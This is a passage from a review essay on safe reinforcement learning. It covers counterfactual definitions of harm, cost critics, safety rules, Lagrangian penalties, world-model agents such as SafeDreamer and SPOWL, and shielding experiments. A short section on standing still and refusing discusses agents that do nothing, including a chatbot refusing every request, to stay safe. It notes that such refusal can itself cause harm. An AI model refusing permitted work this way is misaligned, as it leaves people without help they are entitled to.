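Beckers and colleagues use a broader notion of causation than asking what would have happened without the action. In one example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits him. He would have died anyway without the heart attack, so by a simple comparison it did him no harm. Beckers and colleagues instead hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. He would then have lived without the heart attack, so it counts as harming him.

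The critics also object to the use of a default action. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare, terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the measured harm is zero, because the doctor did just that. Richens, Beard and Thompson reply that the default is only a baseline for comparison and doesn't have to be the morally correct action, so the way to tell whether the drug hurt the patient is to compare it with no drug. They handle cases like Batman's by counting only some of the causal paths from an action to its result, though their critics want a principled way to choose the paths.

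The two definitions give different figures for the same disease. In *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), treatment 1 harms the 16% of patients who die after receiving it but would have survived treatment 2. Treatment 2 harms the 20% of patients it kills, including those the disease would have killed anyway.

Richens, Beard and Thompson answer that people normally judge a medicine against a placebo, not against the best possible choice for each patient. They add a case in which applying the rival definition seems to put the blame on the wrong person. A soldier is drowning, and an officer decides not to swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries to rescue him, and another will shoot him if the officer does not, so the soldier dies either way. Under the rival definition, the officer still harmed him, because the definition allows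 a comparison with an imagined rescue attempt in which the first sharpshooter does not fire.

Both definitions need a causal model, so the dispute does not weaken the argument that avoiding harm requires causal knowledge. The rival definition arguably needs more from the model, because it considers every alternative action. People who would define harm without counterfactuals do challenge the argument. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) compare expected utilities instead, which a randomised trial can estimate. On their definition, a treatment is harmful if it gives worse results on average than the existing standard of care. By that standard, the two treatments for the fatal disease are equally good.

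They argue that counterfactual harm can rank treatments in a circle. In their invented tuberculosis example, at least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, and at least two thirds do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics. The circle arises because each comparison uses a different baseline and ignores the size of the harm. The harm-penalised utility with one fixed default gives each treatment a single score, so it cannot produce a circle. But it still relies on comparisons that nobody can observe, and *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) adds that there is often no single correct notion of harm.

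### Who has to hold the causal model

In any one environment, the harm penalty is a number attached to each action and outcome. For the fatal disease, it is $\lambda/2$ for every death after treatment 2 and zero otherwise. Whoever calculates the penalty needs a causal model, but an agent can learn from it as it would from any other reward, so Theorem 4 does not show that a safe agent must have a causal model.

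In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) do all the causal reasoning before the learning algorithm starts. For each recorded decision, they estimate how likely the chosen action was to leave someone worse off than a reference action, and subtract a penalty from the recorded outcome. They then run fitted Q-iteration, a standard model-free algorithm, unchanged on the adjusted data.

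That reasoning depends on an assumption about how closely a person's outcomes under two actions are correlated, which can't be tested with the data. Suppose a treatment is better than the reference by one point on average, and outcomes under each have a standard deviation of one point. If the two outcomes are uncorrelated, their formula implies that the treatment harms 24% of people. If the correlation is 0.9, it harms about 1%. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of correlations to see how much the conclusions change.

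The agent itself needs the causal model only if it has to recalculate the penalty without help, for example because the environment has changed and no engineer has noticed. It would then be hard to tell from outside whether the agent had the right model. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies agents that act on a world model and correctly predict the effects of their decisions. It proves that an observer who sees only the agent's decisions and their results can bound the harm the agent expects to cause, but cannot determine the exact amount.

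Without the causal model, outcome data still limit how much harm a treatment could do. The share of patients it kills who would otherwise have survived cannot exceed the share who survive without treatment or the share who die with it. For both treatments in the example, the harm is therefore between 0 and 20%. Richens, Beard and Thompson suggest using the upper limit in place of the true harm, which guarantees that the agent is at least as cautious as intended. But both treatments then score $0.8-0.2\lambda$, compared with 0.5 for no treatment, so once $\lambda$ exceeds 1.5 the agent withholds both, even though treatment 1 harms nobody.

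### Safety rules that make no predictions

Many safety constraints require only that certain states never occur, such as a robot falling off the kerb, and don't involve counterfactuals. But forbidding the fall itself is not enough, because a robot heading for the kerb at full speed may be unable to stop while it is still on the pavement.

One solution is to simulate the robot's path before each action. Another is to give it a table of the maximum speed at each distance from the kerb. If the table is right, a robot that obeys it now can always obey it at the next step, and so will never go over the edge. The set of states in which the robot is obeying the table is then positively invariant, meaning that a robot that starts in the set and follows the rule stays in it. The robot only has to look up its current distance, but whoever wrote the table had to know something about braking.

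Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, ask how much of a safety rule an agent has to learn if nobody supplies it. They assume that the agent already has a policy and that the rule replaces an unsafe action with the closest permitted one. The rule then has to permit the best safe action in each state and forbid the unsafe actions that the agent would otherwise choose ahead of it. They call the set of these unsafe actions, each paired with its state, the critical set. Their Theorem 6 proves that a rule permitting the best safe actions produces the right behaviour if and only if it excludes the whole critical set. The rule can be wrong about any other action. For example, a robot that never tries to exceed walking pace behaves the same whether or not its rule permits 50 km/h.

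They tested this on a simulated "hovership", a toy system whose state and action are each a single number. The agent began with a cautious guess at the rule and updated it after each step, without a model of the dynamics. It failed in four of 20 attempts, each at most ten steps long, and the last failure was on the fifteenth attempt. By the end, its actions differed from the best safe ones by an average of 2% of the full range. Its rule still wrongly excluded 43% of the safe combinations of state and action, but the agent rarely needed those.

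An agent whose policy uses only a narrow range of actions needs safety knowledge about only those actions. When the researchers replaced the agent's policy with one that chose actions at random, almost any unsafe action could come up, so the rule had to be accurate nearly everywhere. After about the same amount of experience, the rule missed only 9% of the safe combinations. This resembles the theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues, in which an agent needs a world model because it pursues many goals.

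One limit of this approach is that the agent learned by failing, which is acceptable for a simulated hovership but not for a robot among pedestrians. Another is that the critical set changes when the agent's policy changes. Massiani and colleagues expect predictions from a model to be crucial for real-world applications, though they suggest that the model could predict whether the system will stay in a safe set without predicting its exact state.

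### Cost critics and recovery policies

A cost critic also does without predictions of future states, and it can deal with harm that comes some time after the action. It stores an estimate $Q_c(s,a)$ of the total future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, the agent adjusts the estimate according to what happened:

$$Q_c(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow Q_c(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\big[c_t+\gamma\,Q_c(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})-Q_c(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

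Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment, and the other symbols are those of the constrained Markov decision process. The formula uses the next state $s_{t+1}$ that the agent has just reached, rather than a prediction of it.

Suppose a left turn takes a delivery robot into a crowded alley, where it often bumps into someone three steps later. After the first collision, the robot raises its estimate of harm only for the last step. On later trips, it also raises the estimate for the step before, and eventually for the turn itself. The robot then avoids turning left.

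Some designers pair a cost critic with a recovery policy, a second policy trained only to get the agent out of danger. When the critic's estimate for a proposed action exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy takes over until the estimate falls again. It might have learned to slow down and move towards the wall. The combination works much like a shield, but uses learned estimates of cost instead of a model of the environment.

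A critic's drawback is that it combines everything about a situation into one number. If the city closes the alley to pedestrians, the robot has to make many more trips before the critic's estimate falls. If the operator decides that the robot should also avoid bumping into dogs, the critic has to learn about dogs from new collisions. A world model that already predicted where dogs would be could apply the new rule immediately.

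### Counting what has to be known

The difference in size is clear in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, which has 100 state-action pairs.

| What the agent stores | Size |
|---|---|
| One action for each state | 20 choices, about 46 bits |
| A table of allowed actions | 100 yes-or-no entries |
| A cost critic | 100 numbers |
| A full transition table | 1,900 free numbers |

The transition table contains 20 probabilities for each of the 100 combinations. Each set of 20 must add up to one, so the last probability follows from the other 19, which leaves 1,900 independent probabilities.

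A rule for one fixed policy can be even smaller. Suppose the agent's first choice of action is safe in 17 of 20 states, and its second choice is safe in the other three. The rule has to permit the agent's best safe action in every state and forbid its unsafe first choice in those three. The remaining 77 entries in the table of allowed actions can be wrong without affecting behaviour.

But working out the table of allowed actions requires knowing which next states are possible after each action, or 2,000 yes-or-no facts. A designer can start by forbidding every action that might lead directly to failure. If this leaves some state with no permitted action, the designer must treat that state as a failure too, forbid any action that might lead to it, and repeat until nothing changes. If the constraint allows a small risk of failure, the designer generally also needs the probabilities, which means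 the full transition table.

So an agent can follow a safety rule with far less knowledge than it takes to derive one. It can learn the rule from failures, as the hovership did, or get it from someone else. A robot that obeys a speed limit benefits from what traffic engineers know about stopping distances without needing to know it itself.

### Standing still and refusing

An agent that does nothing needs the least knowledge. A robot that never leaves its dock and a chatbot that refuses every request both stay safe without knowing what is dangerous.

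Under the definition of counterfactual harm, the default action always has zero harm. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues object that if doctors leave everyone untreated, "we end up harming nobody". If treatment 2 is the only drug available, its harm-penalised utility is $0.8-0.1\lambda$, compared with 0.5 for no treatment. An agent with $\lambda$ above 3 therefore treats nobody, and 50% of its patients survive instead of 80%. In the aripiprazole example, $\lambda$ was as high as 100.

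A designer can also get around Theorem 4 by rewarding inaction. The proof compares two actions other than the default, so it works if the agent has to choose between them. If the agent may also take the default action, the designer can reward it only for doing so. That objective involves no counterfactuals and, by this definition, does not lead to harm in any environment. The theorem is therefore a problem for agents that are supposed to be useful.

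Whether inaction counts as harmless depends on the default it is compared with. If the default is treatment 1, because clinical guidelines require it, a doctor who leaves everyone untreated harms the 30% of patients who are neither robust nor resistant. Richens, Beard and Thompson leave the choice of default to whoever is asking about harm. If someone asks a chatbot how to treat an overdose, a refusal is harmless when the default is silence, but it may be deadly when the default is a good answer.

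Doing nothing can also be physically dangerous. A car that stops on a railway crossing is in danger, and the robot in West Hollywood had fully stopped when the man on the scooter ran into it. An agent in these situations has to know enough to choose a better action.

### Which constraints demand prediction

Some constraints do not require prediction. A fixed rule, such as stopping whenever a person is close, is enough when the agent can recognise the danger on sight and the correct response is always the same. This fits the theorem that agents with only immediate goals need no world model.

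Avoiding delayed harm requires some kind of foresight. A cost critic can supply it if the harm happens often enough during training, but that is a poor way to learn about fatal collisions. Harm that is both delayed and too serious to learn from experience has to be predicted by the agent, the engineer who writes its rules, or the designer of a simulator where the agent can fail safely.

The strongest argument for a world model inside the agent comes from novel dangers. When a delivery robot meets a tram for the first time, its table of allowed actions has no entry for trams and its cost critic has no relevant training data. Stopping is safe on the pavement but not on the rails. To get off the rails in time, the robot has to combine what it knows about moving objects with what it knows about its own speed. An agent will often face this kind of problem if it must keep working in unfamiliar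 conditions and can't safely stop and call for help.

Counterfactual constraints require the most knowledge, since even perfect next-state predictions may not be enough to satisfy them. But they apply only if the operator cares whether someone would have been hurt anyway. Most safe reinforcement learning counts harms as they occur, so a robot can stay under a limit of one collision per thousand trips without knowing whether the people it hit would have been hurt without it.

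## Safe reinforcement learning experiments with and without a world model

An agent can meet many safety constraints without a world model, but researchers in safe reinforcement learning often give it one anyway. Their experiments provide good evidence for claim (b), that safety constraints lead designers to add a world model, but much less for claim (c), that training under a constraint makes a given model more accurate.

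### Turning a cost limit into a price

A cost limit caps the total harm an agent may do, but it does not settle whether one particular shortcut is worth the risk. Most methods settle this with the adjustable penalty weight $\lambda$, known as a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a price on harm:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

Here $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the policy's expected total reward and cost, and $d$ is the limit. After each round of training, the simplest algorithms change the price in proportion to how far the agent is over or under the limit:

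$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha\,(J_c-d)\big)$$

Suppose a delivery robot may bump into people at most twice a day. Once a day it takes a shortcut through a market, which saves time worth 3 points but causes two extra bumps. At a penalty of 1 point per bump, the shortcut is worth taking. But the robot now averages four bumps a day, so with $\alpha=0.1$ the penalty rises by 0.2 each round. After three rounds it is 1.6, the shortcut loses more points than it gains, and the robot goes around the market. Its average falls to two bumps a day and the penalty stops rising.

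PPO-Lagrangian, a standard model-free method, applies a weighted safety penalty directly to its policy updates and uses a cost critic to estimate future cost. However, the penalty's weight responds only to harm that has already happened, and it can oscillate around the right level. Some versions therefore also adjust the weight based on how fast the cost is rising and how long it has been too high.

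### The Safety-Gymnasium tasks

Many of the experiments use Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, or its predecessor, Safety Gym. In the Goal task, a robot drives to a green circle, which then moves somewhere else. In Push, it pushes a box to a target, and in Button, it presses whichever button is lit. The simplest robot, Point, can only turn and move forwards or backwards. Car has two driven wheels, and Doggo and Ant walk on four legs.

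The robot earns reward for making progress and a bonus for each success. It incurs a cost for entering marked danger zones, touching fragile vases or, in the Button task, colliding with moving objects called gremlins. Level 2 of a task has more obstacles than level 1. PointGoal2, for example, is level 2 of the Goal task with the Point robot.

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) note in *SafeDreamer* that the robot starts in a safe place and can stay there, so a low cost means little unless the reward is also high.

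### Discarding dangerous plans

An agent with a world model can reject a dangerous action before trying it. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes a planner that does this. It draws 500 random sequences of eight actions and predicts where each would take the robot. It discards every sequence it expects to break a rule, ranks the rest by reward and keeps the best 12. If every sequence looks unsafe, it keeps the ones it predicts to be least unsafe. It then draws 500 new sequences resembling the ones it kept, and repeats the process up to eight times. The robot carries out only the first action of the chosen sequence before planning again.

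Searching through hundreds of imagined futures can lead to what *Towards Safe World Models* calls model exploitation. If the model wrongly predicts clear ground along one route, the planner is especially likely to choose that route because it looks safe and fast. Liu and colleagues reduce this risk by training four or five networks on different samples of the data and judging each plan by the most pessimistic prediction.

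They also compared discarding unsafe plans with subtracting a large penalty from their scores. Both planners used the same type of world model and the same settings. In the first 10,000 steps of PointGoal1, the planner that discarded plans broke the rules 16 times, compared with 184 times for the one that used penalties. In PointGoal2, the figures were 231 and 746. Liu and colleagues explain that when penalties are used near a hazard, most of the 12 best-scoring plans may still be unsafe, and these pull the next round of sampling towards danger. The safer planner earned slightly less reward. The large gain in safety came from changing how the planner used its predictions, although each planner also learned from the data it collected itself.

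Latyshev and colleagues found that a strict fixed threshold for discarding plans can stop learning almost completely. The policy is unsafe early in training, so predicted long-term costs are high and few plans pass. With a looser threshold, violations rise steeply. Their agent, SPOWL, sets the threshold by comparing plans with the suggestions of a separately trained safe policy. It keeps a plan only if the plan's predicted reward is at least as high as the average for those suggestions and its predicted cost is no higher than their average. The robot follows the resulting plan only if its estimates of long-term reward and cost favour the plan over the safe policy's action.

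A planner with perfect predictions can still be unsafe if it doesn't look far enough ahead. Huang and colleagues tested a planner that used the simulator as its world model, so its forecasts were exact. It looked 15 steps ahead and had no estimate of costs beyond that. It struggled to stay safe in PointButton1, which has moving obstacles called gremlins. A cost critic could have supplied the missing estimate of later costs.

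### How much a world model helps

Huang and colleagues' agent, SafeDreamer, learns mainly from camera images. Its world model compresses each image into a compact code, called a latent state, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. It also uses the latent state to predict the reward and the safety cost, and to reconstruct the image. One version of the agent uses these predictions to plan each action. Another trains a policy on imagined sequences of 15 steps, with a Lagrange multiplier setting how heavily the safety cost counts against the reward.

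On five camera-based tasks, the version of SafeDreamer that trains in imagination had a 94.3% lower safety cost than LAMBDA, an earlier model-based agent, while earning a similar reward. But both agents have a world model and a cost limit. LAMBDA builds on the first version of an agent called Dreamer, while SafeDreamer builds on the third, so their models and training methods differ. The result therefore does not show what either the model or the constraint contributed.

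Latyshev and colleagues ran a broader comparison. They built SPOWL on TD-MPC2, a model-based agent that ignores cost, and tested both alongside SafeDreamer and several model-free methods. Each cell in the table below gives reward, then cost, after 5 million steps.

| Task | TD-MPC2 (no constraint) | SPOWL | SafeDreamer | PPO-Lagrangian (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 27.5 / 52.3 | 26.9 / 1.5 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 14.5 / 19.7 |
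| PointGoal2 | 27.4 / 179.0 | 13.7 / 4.8 | 5.2 / 0 | 2.0 / 33.7 |
| PointPush1 | 20.8 / 34.2 | 18.7 / 1.8 | 12.5 / 7.3 | 4.4 / 24.2 |
| PointButton1 | 33.4 / 103.3 | 10.0 / 5.4 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 3.7 / 33.6 |
| CarGoal1 | 34.8 / 51.2 | 31.3 / 1.0 | 6.6 / 0 | 18.4 / 30.5 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 27.9 / 72.6 | 19.0 / 0.3 | 1.1 / 0 | 0 / 21.8 |
| AntGoal1 | 61.0 / 70.9 | 38.9 / 2.0 | 0.2 / 0 | 5.1 / 23.6 |

SPOWL earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian at a much lower cost in every task. Tightening PPO-Lagrangian's cost limit did not let it match SPOWL. With a limit of 2 instead of 25, its reward on PointGoal1 fell from 14.5 to 8.5, and its cost was 13.5, still far above the limit. The model-free methods might have done better with more experience, since they usually need far more than 5 million steps.

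SPOWL also lost reward by being safer. It earned 98% as much reward as TD-MPC2 on PointGoal1, but only half as much on PointGoal2 and 30% as much on PointButton1. If constrained training did improve SPOWL's world model, the improvement did not make up for the reward the agent lost by avoiding danger.

SafeDreamer did much worse here than in its developers' own experiments. Latyshev and colleagues gave every agent numerical sensor readings, whereas SafeDreamer's main results come from camera images. Its zero cost on AntGoal1 is misleading because it could not start collecting data on that task. SafeDreamer needs episodes longer than 16 steps, and the Ant's episodes can end sooner.

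World models also reduce how much real experience an agent needs. In *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021) trained simulated walking robots partly on data generated by a world model. Their agent matched the performance of model-free methods with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and met the constraints about as well in the end, though slightly less consistently during training. Shorter training also reduced the total safety cost. In a task where an Ant robot had to run without getting too close to walls, the agent accumulated a cost of 18,000 before reaching a good, safe policy, compared with at least 385,000 for the model-free methods.

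That is strong practical support for claim (b), but the advantage did not hold in every environment. Zanger and colleagues report that their agent did poorly in preliminary tests on Safety Gym, where the robot sees only part of its surroundings.

### Comparisons that vary the wrong thing

Most of these studies keep the constraint fixed and change the algorithm, so they can show that a world model helps an agent stay safe, but not that a constraint improves the world model.

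TD-MPC2 and SPOWL are fairly close to the right comparison, because SPOWL is based on TD-MPC2 and only SPOWL has a constraint. But SPOWL also adds predictors of immediate and long-term cost, a safe policy, a new rule for selecting plans and a way to switch between the plan and the policy. Any difference between their world models could come from one of these changes rather than from the constraint.

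Comparing SafeDreamer with DreamerV3, the unconstrained agent it extends, may be slightly cleaner because both can train a policy in imagination, so the planner need not change. In a car-racing game where skidding counts as harm, DreamerV3 had a reward of 775 and a cost of 580, while SafeDreamer had a reward of 763 and a cost of 0.04. In a harder racing environment, DreamerV3 had a reward of 32 and a cost of 56, while SafeDreamer had a reward of 25 and a cost of 0.43. Avoiding harm can therefore reduce reward only slightly in one environment and much more in another. These results don't show which agent was better at predicting the next state.

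SafeDreamer's world model learns to predict cost alongside images and rewards, so the cost signal can influence what the latent state represents. However, the cost limit and the weight on the cost penalty appear only in the part of the algorithm that chooses actions or trains the policy. Tightening the limit can therefore change the world model only by changing what the agent experiences.

Zanger and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why a constraint might nevertheless create demand for accuracy. They derive a bound on the true cost of a new policy $\pi'$, given the cost of the current policy $\pi$:

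$$J_c(\pi')\ \le\ J_c(\pi)+\Delta_m+\frac{4\,\delta\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\Delta_m$ is the change in cost estimated with the model. The last term allows for error in that estimate. In it, $\epsilon$ grows with the model's error and with the difference between the two policies, and $\delta$ is the largest one-step change in the model's estimate of cost. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=1$, the last term is $400\epsilon$. If the limit leaves room for only 0.4 more cost, $\epsilon$ must be at most 0.001 to guarantee safety. A strict limit therefore requires either a very accurate model or very small changes to the policy.

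But designers can also rely less on the model. Zanger and colleagues train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign of error. When disagreement is high, their algorithm uses more real data and cuts imagined sequences short. SPOWL likewise uses its safe policy instead of a plan when the plan looks no better. These precautions make the agent safer without making the model more accurate.

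*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) notes that an inaccurate model can make a policy too cautious, which lowers its reward, or can fail to flag dangerous states. Designers who want safe and capable agents therefore have a reason to improve their models, but that reason does not by itself make ordinary training produce more accurate ones.

### Does a safe agent need to see the whole picture?

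SafeDreamer's results support the idea that a safe agent benefits from a world model that captures as much of its surroundings as possible. When Huang and colleagues stopped training its model to reconstruct camera images in PointGoal1, the agent learned the task more slowly and its cost did not fall. In PointGoal2, enlarging the latent state reduced the cost further. The researchers suggest that a model that reconstructs observations more precisely may also predict costs more accurately.

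Latyshev and colleagues got a quite different result with SPOWL, whose model learns to predict only its own next latent state, along with rewards, costs and their long-term totals. When they added a decoder, which reconstructs the observation from the latent state, safety did not improve and the agent earned much less reward. They suspect that reconstruction interfered with learning what was valuable.

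The two results are compatible, because the agents depend on reconstruction to different degrees. When SafeDreamer uses images, its model may need reconstruction to learn that an object is there, since an image contains thousands of pixels and costs are rare. SafeDreamer depends on reconstruction even more when it uses sensor readings, because it then calculates the cost from the reconstructed observation. SPOWL receives distances and speeds directly from sensors and has several other training signals to organise its latent state. The SafeDreamer experiment also removed reconstruction from an agent designed around it, whereas the SPOWL experiment added it to an agent designed to work without it.

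A model can be richer, in that it reproduces more detail, without being more useful for safety. The value equivalence principle of Grimm and colleagues implies that, for a robot crossing a room, an accurate distance to the nearest vase matters more than an accurate pattern on the carpet. Image quality would therefore be a poor test of claim (c), because a constraint could make a model better at predicting collisions while its reconstructions became worse.

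Detail might matter more if the safety rule changed, for example to keep the robot off the carpet. SPOWL's model might have discarded all information about the carpet because the carpet had never affected the reward or the cost.

### Learning which states are dangerous

An agent can also learn about danger in a form much simpler than a world model. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) train a network to estimate how many steps separate the agent from harm. For each state, the network gives a probability for each range of distances, based on what happened after similar states in the past. The agent receives this estimate along with its usual observations. The network is not a world model because it does not predict the next state or take the action as an input.

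It still helped considerably when Mani and colleagues added it to Constrained Policy Optimization, a standard model-free method. On PointGoal1, average reward rose from 6.3 to 11.6, and violations fell from 1.61 to 1.49 per hundred steps. In a driving simulator, the success rate rose from 9% to 47%, and total cost during training fell by about a quarter.

A smaller experiment, using a game adapted from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, suggests why. An agent has to cross an island without stepping into the water. A standard agent, penalised for falling in, came to rate nearly every square as bad and often moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until time ran out. When the researchers gave the agent each square's distance from the water, it learned to distinguish dangerous squares from safe ones, explored more of the island and reached the goal.

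The standard agent had a safety penalty but learned something closer to a general avoidance of movement. It made finer distinctions only when it also received a signal about distance. This is evidence against the idea that a safety penalty automatically gives an agent a more detailed understanding of its environment.

What the network learns can carry over to other tasks. Mani and colleagues trained it on PointButton1 and then used it, unchanged, for an agent learning PointGoal1. That agent learned faster than one without the network, though a network trained on PointGoal1 from the start led to better final performance. Training for safety can thus help an agent learn a new task faster even if it has no world model.

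The network's main weakness is in detecting distant danger. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long one-way track that ends somewhere unsafe. Entering the track commits the agent to the danger, but the network rates the entrance as safe because the harm is many steps away.

### A constraint that helped without improving the model

*SafeDojo* (2026) trained a robot arm to handle objects without hitting nearby obstacles. The arm's policy is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers first trained a video world model for each group of four tasks on 1,500 simulated recordings, half of which contained collisions. The policy then practised entirely inside the world model, where a Lagrange multiplier weighted the penalty for predicted collisions.

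With a world model, the arm completed 53% of tasks without a collision, compared with 45% for the best alternative, a constrained model-free method. When the researchers moved the obstacles to places the agents had not encountered in training, the two methods were practically tied, at 49.6% and 49.5%. The world model's advantage therefore did not extend to unfamiliar layouts, where the argument for having one is strongest.

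An additional test on a single task separates the effect of the constraint from that of the model. The constraint raised the arm's completion rate from 40% to 60%, and its rate of completion without a collision from 34% to 48%. The researchers explain that shortcuts through obstacles can block the arm, loosen its grip or knock the target out of place. Training the policy did not update the world model, so the gain can't have come from a better one.

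The size of this gain is uncertain, however, because the results were very sensitive to the initial penalty for a collision. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, too few for the penalty to adjust fully. The arm completed the task 74% of the time with an initial penalty of 0.2, 60% with 0.3, and only 36% with 0.6. Choosing a different initial penalty could therefore matter as much as removing the constraint.

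Predicted future states also added surprisingly little to the estimate of danger. The component that predicts collisions uses the current latent state and the proposed movements. Adding the predicted future states raised safe completions only from 48% to 50% and lowered overall completions from 60% to 58%. Using the future states alone reduced safe completions to 36%, perhaps because prediction errors accumulate. The policy could still practise safely in the world model, but the estimate of danger worked much like a cost critic.

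Keeping the predicted cost under a limit also does not prove that an agent is safe. In *SafeDojo*, the average predicted cost was 0.101, well below the limit of 0.2, but the paper acknowledges that this does not establish that the arm would meet the constraint in use. *Towards Safe World Models* makes the same point more generally, noting that the model may have predicted the cost wrongly or the cost may leave out some kinds of harm.

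Designers can even add the safety requirement after the world model is finished. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) first trained a model of a driving game on recordings that contained no rewards. A person then drove inside the model, compared pairs of short clips and indicated when safety was the reason for preferring one. The agent learned from these judgements to avoid grass, potholes and other cars, but the safety requirement did not affect its world model, which was already trained.

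A safety requirement could still improve such models by changing what designers put in the training data. A designer who cared only about moving objects quickly would have less reason to make collisions half of the recordings. But the improvement would then come from the choice of data, which a designer could make without constraining the agent.

### The missing measurement

None of these studies reports how accurately the same world model predicts the next state with and without the constraint, and no other reinforcement learning study appears to either. Some come close to making this comparison. Huang and colleagues show SafeDreamer's video forecasts for the next 45 steps, but not DreamerV3's. *SafeDojo* measures the quality of predicted video on held-out recordings, but does not train a second model without the collision data.

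The closest measurement comes from system identification, the branch of engineering that infers a system's behaviour from data. In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) studied a simulated object moving in two dimensions under random disturbances. Their algorithm repeatedly tries the control with the most uncertain outcome among those predicted with high confidence to be safe. They measured the learned model's error at three safety thresholds and with no constraint. Predictions became more accurate as the constraint loosened, because the algorithm could collect data from a wider range of situations.

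This is the opposite of what claim (c) predicts, but it tests only part of the claim. Brogat-Motte and colleagues fit the model of the object's motion separately from the estimate of safety, so the constraint could affect the predictions only through the data. In an agent like SafeDreamer, the cost signal also helps train the world model directly, which might improve its predictions of dangerous situations even if the agent encounters fewer of them.

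## Shields and restricted exploration: does safety starve or feed the model?

An agent with a perfect shield never has an accident, so a shield might narrow the agent's data even more than the constraint did in Brogat-Motte and colleagues' experiment. What such an agent learns about danger depends largely on where the information built into the shield comes from.

### Three sources of a shield's knowledge

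In the original form of shielding, an engineer supplies a model of the environment before training. This model is an abstraction that leaves out everything irrelevant to the safety rule. For a delivery robot beside a canal, it might include position, speed and the chance of slipping, but not the customer's address. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates the process for small grid worlds, including one where an agent crosses slippery ground next to lava. The software generates a formal model of the grid, calculates the risk of every action in every state, and blocks actions that are too risky. According to the paper, one benefit is that a shielded agent can concentrate on its task instead of learning by trial and error how to avoid harm.

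Bounded prescience shielding, which Giacobbe and colleagues introduced in 2021, runs the simulator itself a few steps ahead before each action to check that a safe continuation exists. Like Huang and colleagues' planner with exact forecasts, it can miss dangers further ahead. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, give the example of a robot on a conveyor belt leading to a pool of acid, where the shield detects the acid only when the robot can no longer get off.

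The third kind, latent shielding, relies on the world model that the agent is learning. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) introduced it for environments where nobody can supply an abstraction or a simulator. Some newer shields, such as the one in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), combine this idea with cost critics.

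An agent with either of the first two shields can be safe without learning the dynamics. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows how little it may learn about avoiding danger. The researchers trained agents to win a game of snake by cutting off a rival, and regularly tested them without a shield. In the tests after 270,000 episodes, the agent trained without a shield outperformed every agent trained with one. Deducting 100 points for each blocked action did not close the gap. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) likewise warns that agents rely on a shield too heavily to cope if it suddenly disappears. It recommends applying the shield less and less often, so that the agent begins to face the consequences of unsafe actions. Both papers are about behaviour, so they do not show how well a shielded agent could predict danger.

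### The latent shielding experiment

He and colleagues carried out the most direct early test of how a shield affects an agent's world model. They started with Dreamer, an earlier version of the agent that SafeDreamer extends. To the three terms of its world model's training loss, they added a fourth, for predicting violations of the safety rule:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{model}}=\mathcal L_{\text{observation}}+\mathcal L_{\text{reward}}+\mathcal L_{\text{KL}}+\mathcal L_{\text{violation}}$$

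The KL term covers the forecasts of the next latent state. The violation term is a weighted cross-entropy, which for a single state has the form

$$-\,w\,u\log\hat u-(1-u)\log(1-\hat u)$$

Here $u$ is 1 if the state is unsafe and 0 otherwise, $\hat u$ is the predicted probability that it is unsafe, and $w = 3$ is the extra weight on violations. For an unsafe state, the loss is 6.9 if the model predicted a 10% chance that it was unsafe and 0.3 if it predicted a 90% chance. Like the cost signal in SafeDreamer, this term can influence what the latent state represents, so it might improve the world model directly.

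In the main test, an agent moved around a grid that it saw only as an image, collecting targets and avoiding red squares. Before each move, the shield used the world model to simulate 20 possible two-step futures. If too many contained a violation, the shield searched for another action. The agent also received a penalty whenever the shield intervened or a violation occurred. The researchers trained five copies of each agent from different random starting points. The table gives average results for a fixed grid and for grids that changed between episodes.

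| Agent | Fixed grid: reward | Fixed grid: violations per test episode | Fixed grid: violations in training | Changing grids: reward | Changing grids: violations per test episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent shield | 15,067 | 0.30 | 1,262 | 8,084 | 4.50 |
| No shield | 13,148 | 2.25 | 2,306 | 6,825 | 33.7 |
| Shield with simulator access | 12,468 | 0 | 0 | 1,938 | 0 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization (model-free) | −2,925 | 13.43 | 16,455 | −1,588 | 19.60 |

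The latent shield cut test violations to about a seventh on both kinds of grid and increased the reward. The shield with simulator access prevented every violation, but on the changing grids its agent received less than a third of the unshielded agent's reward.

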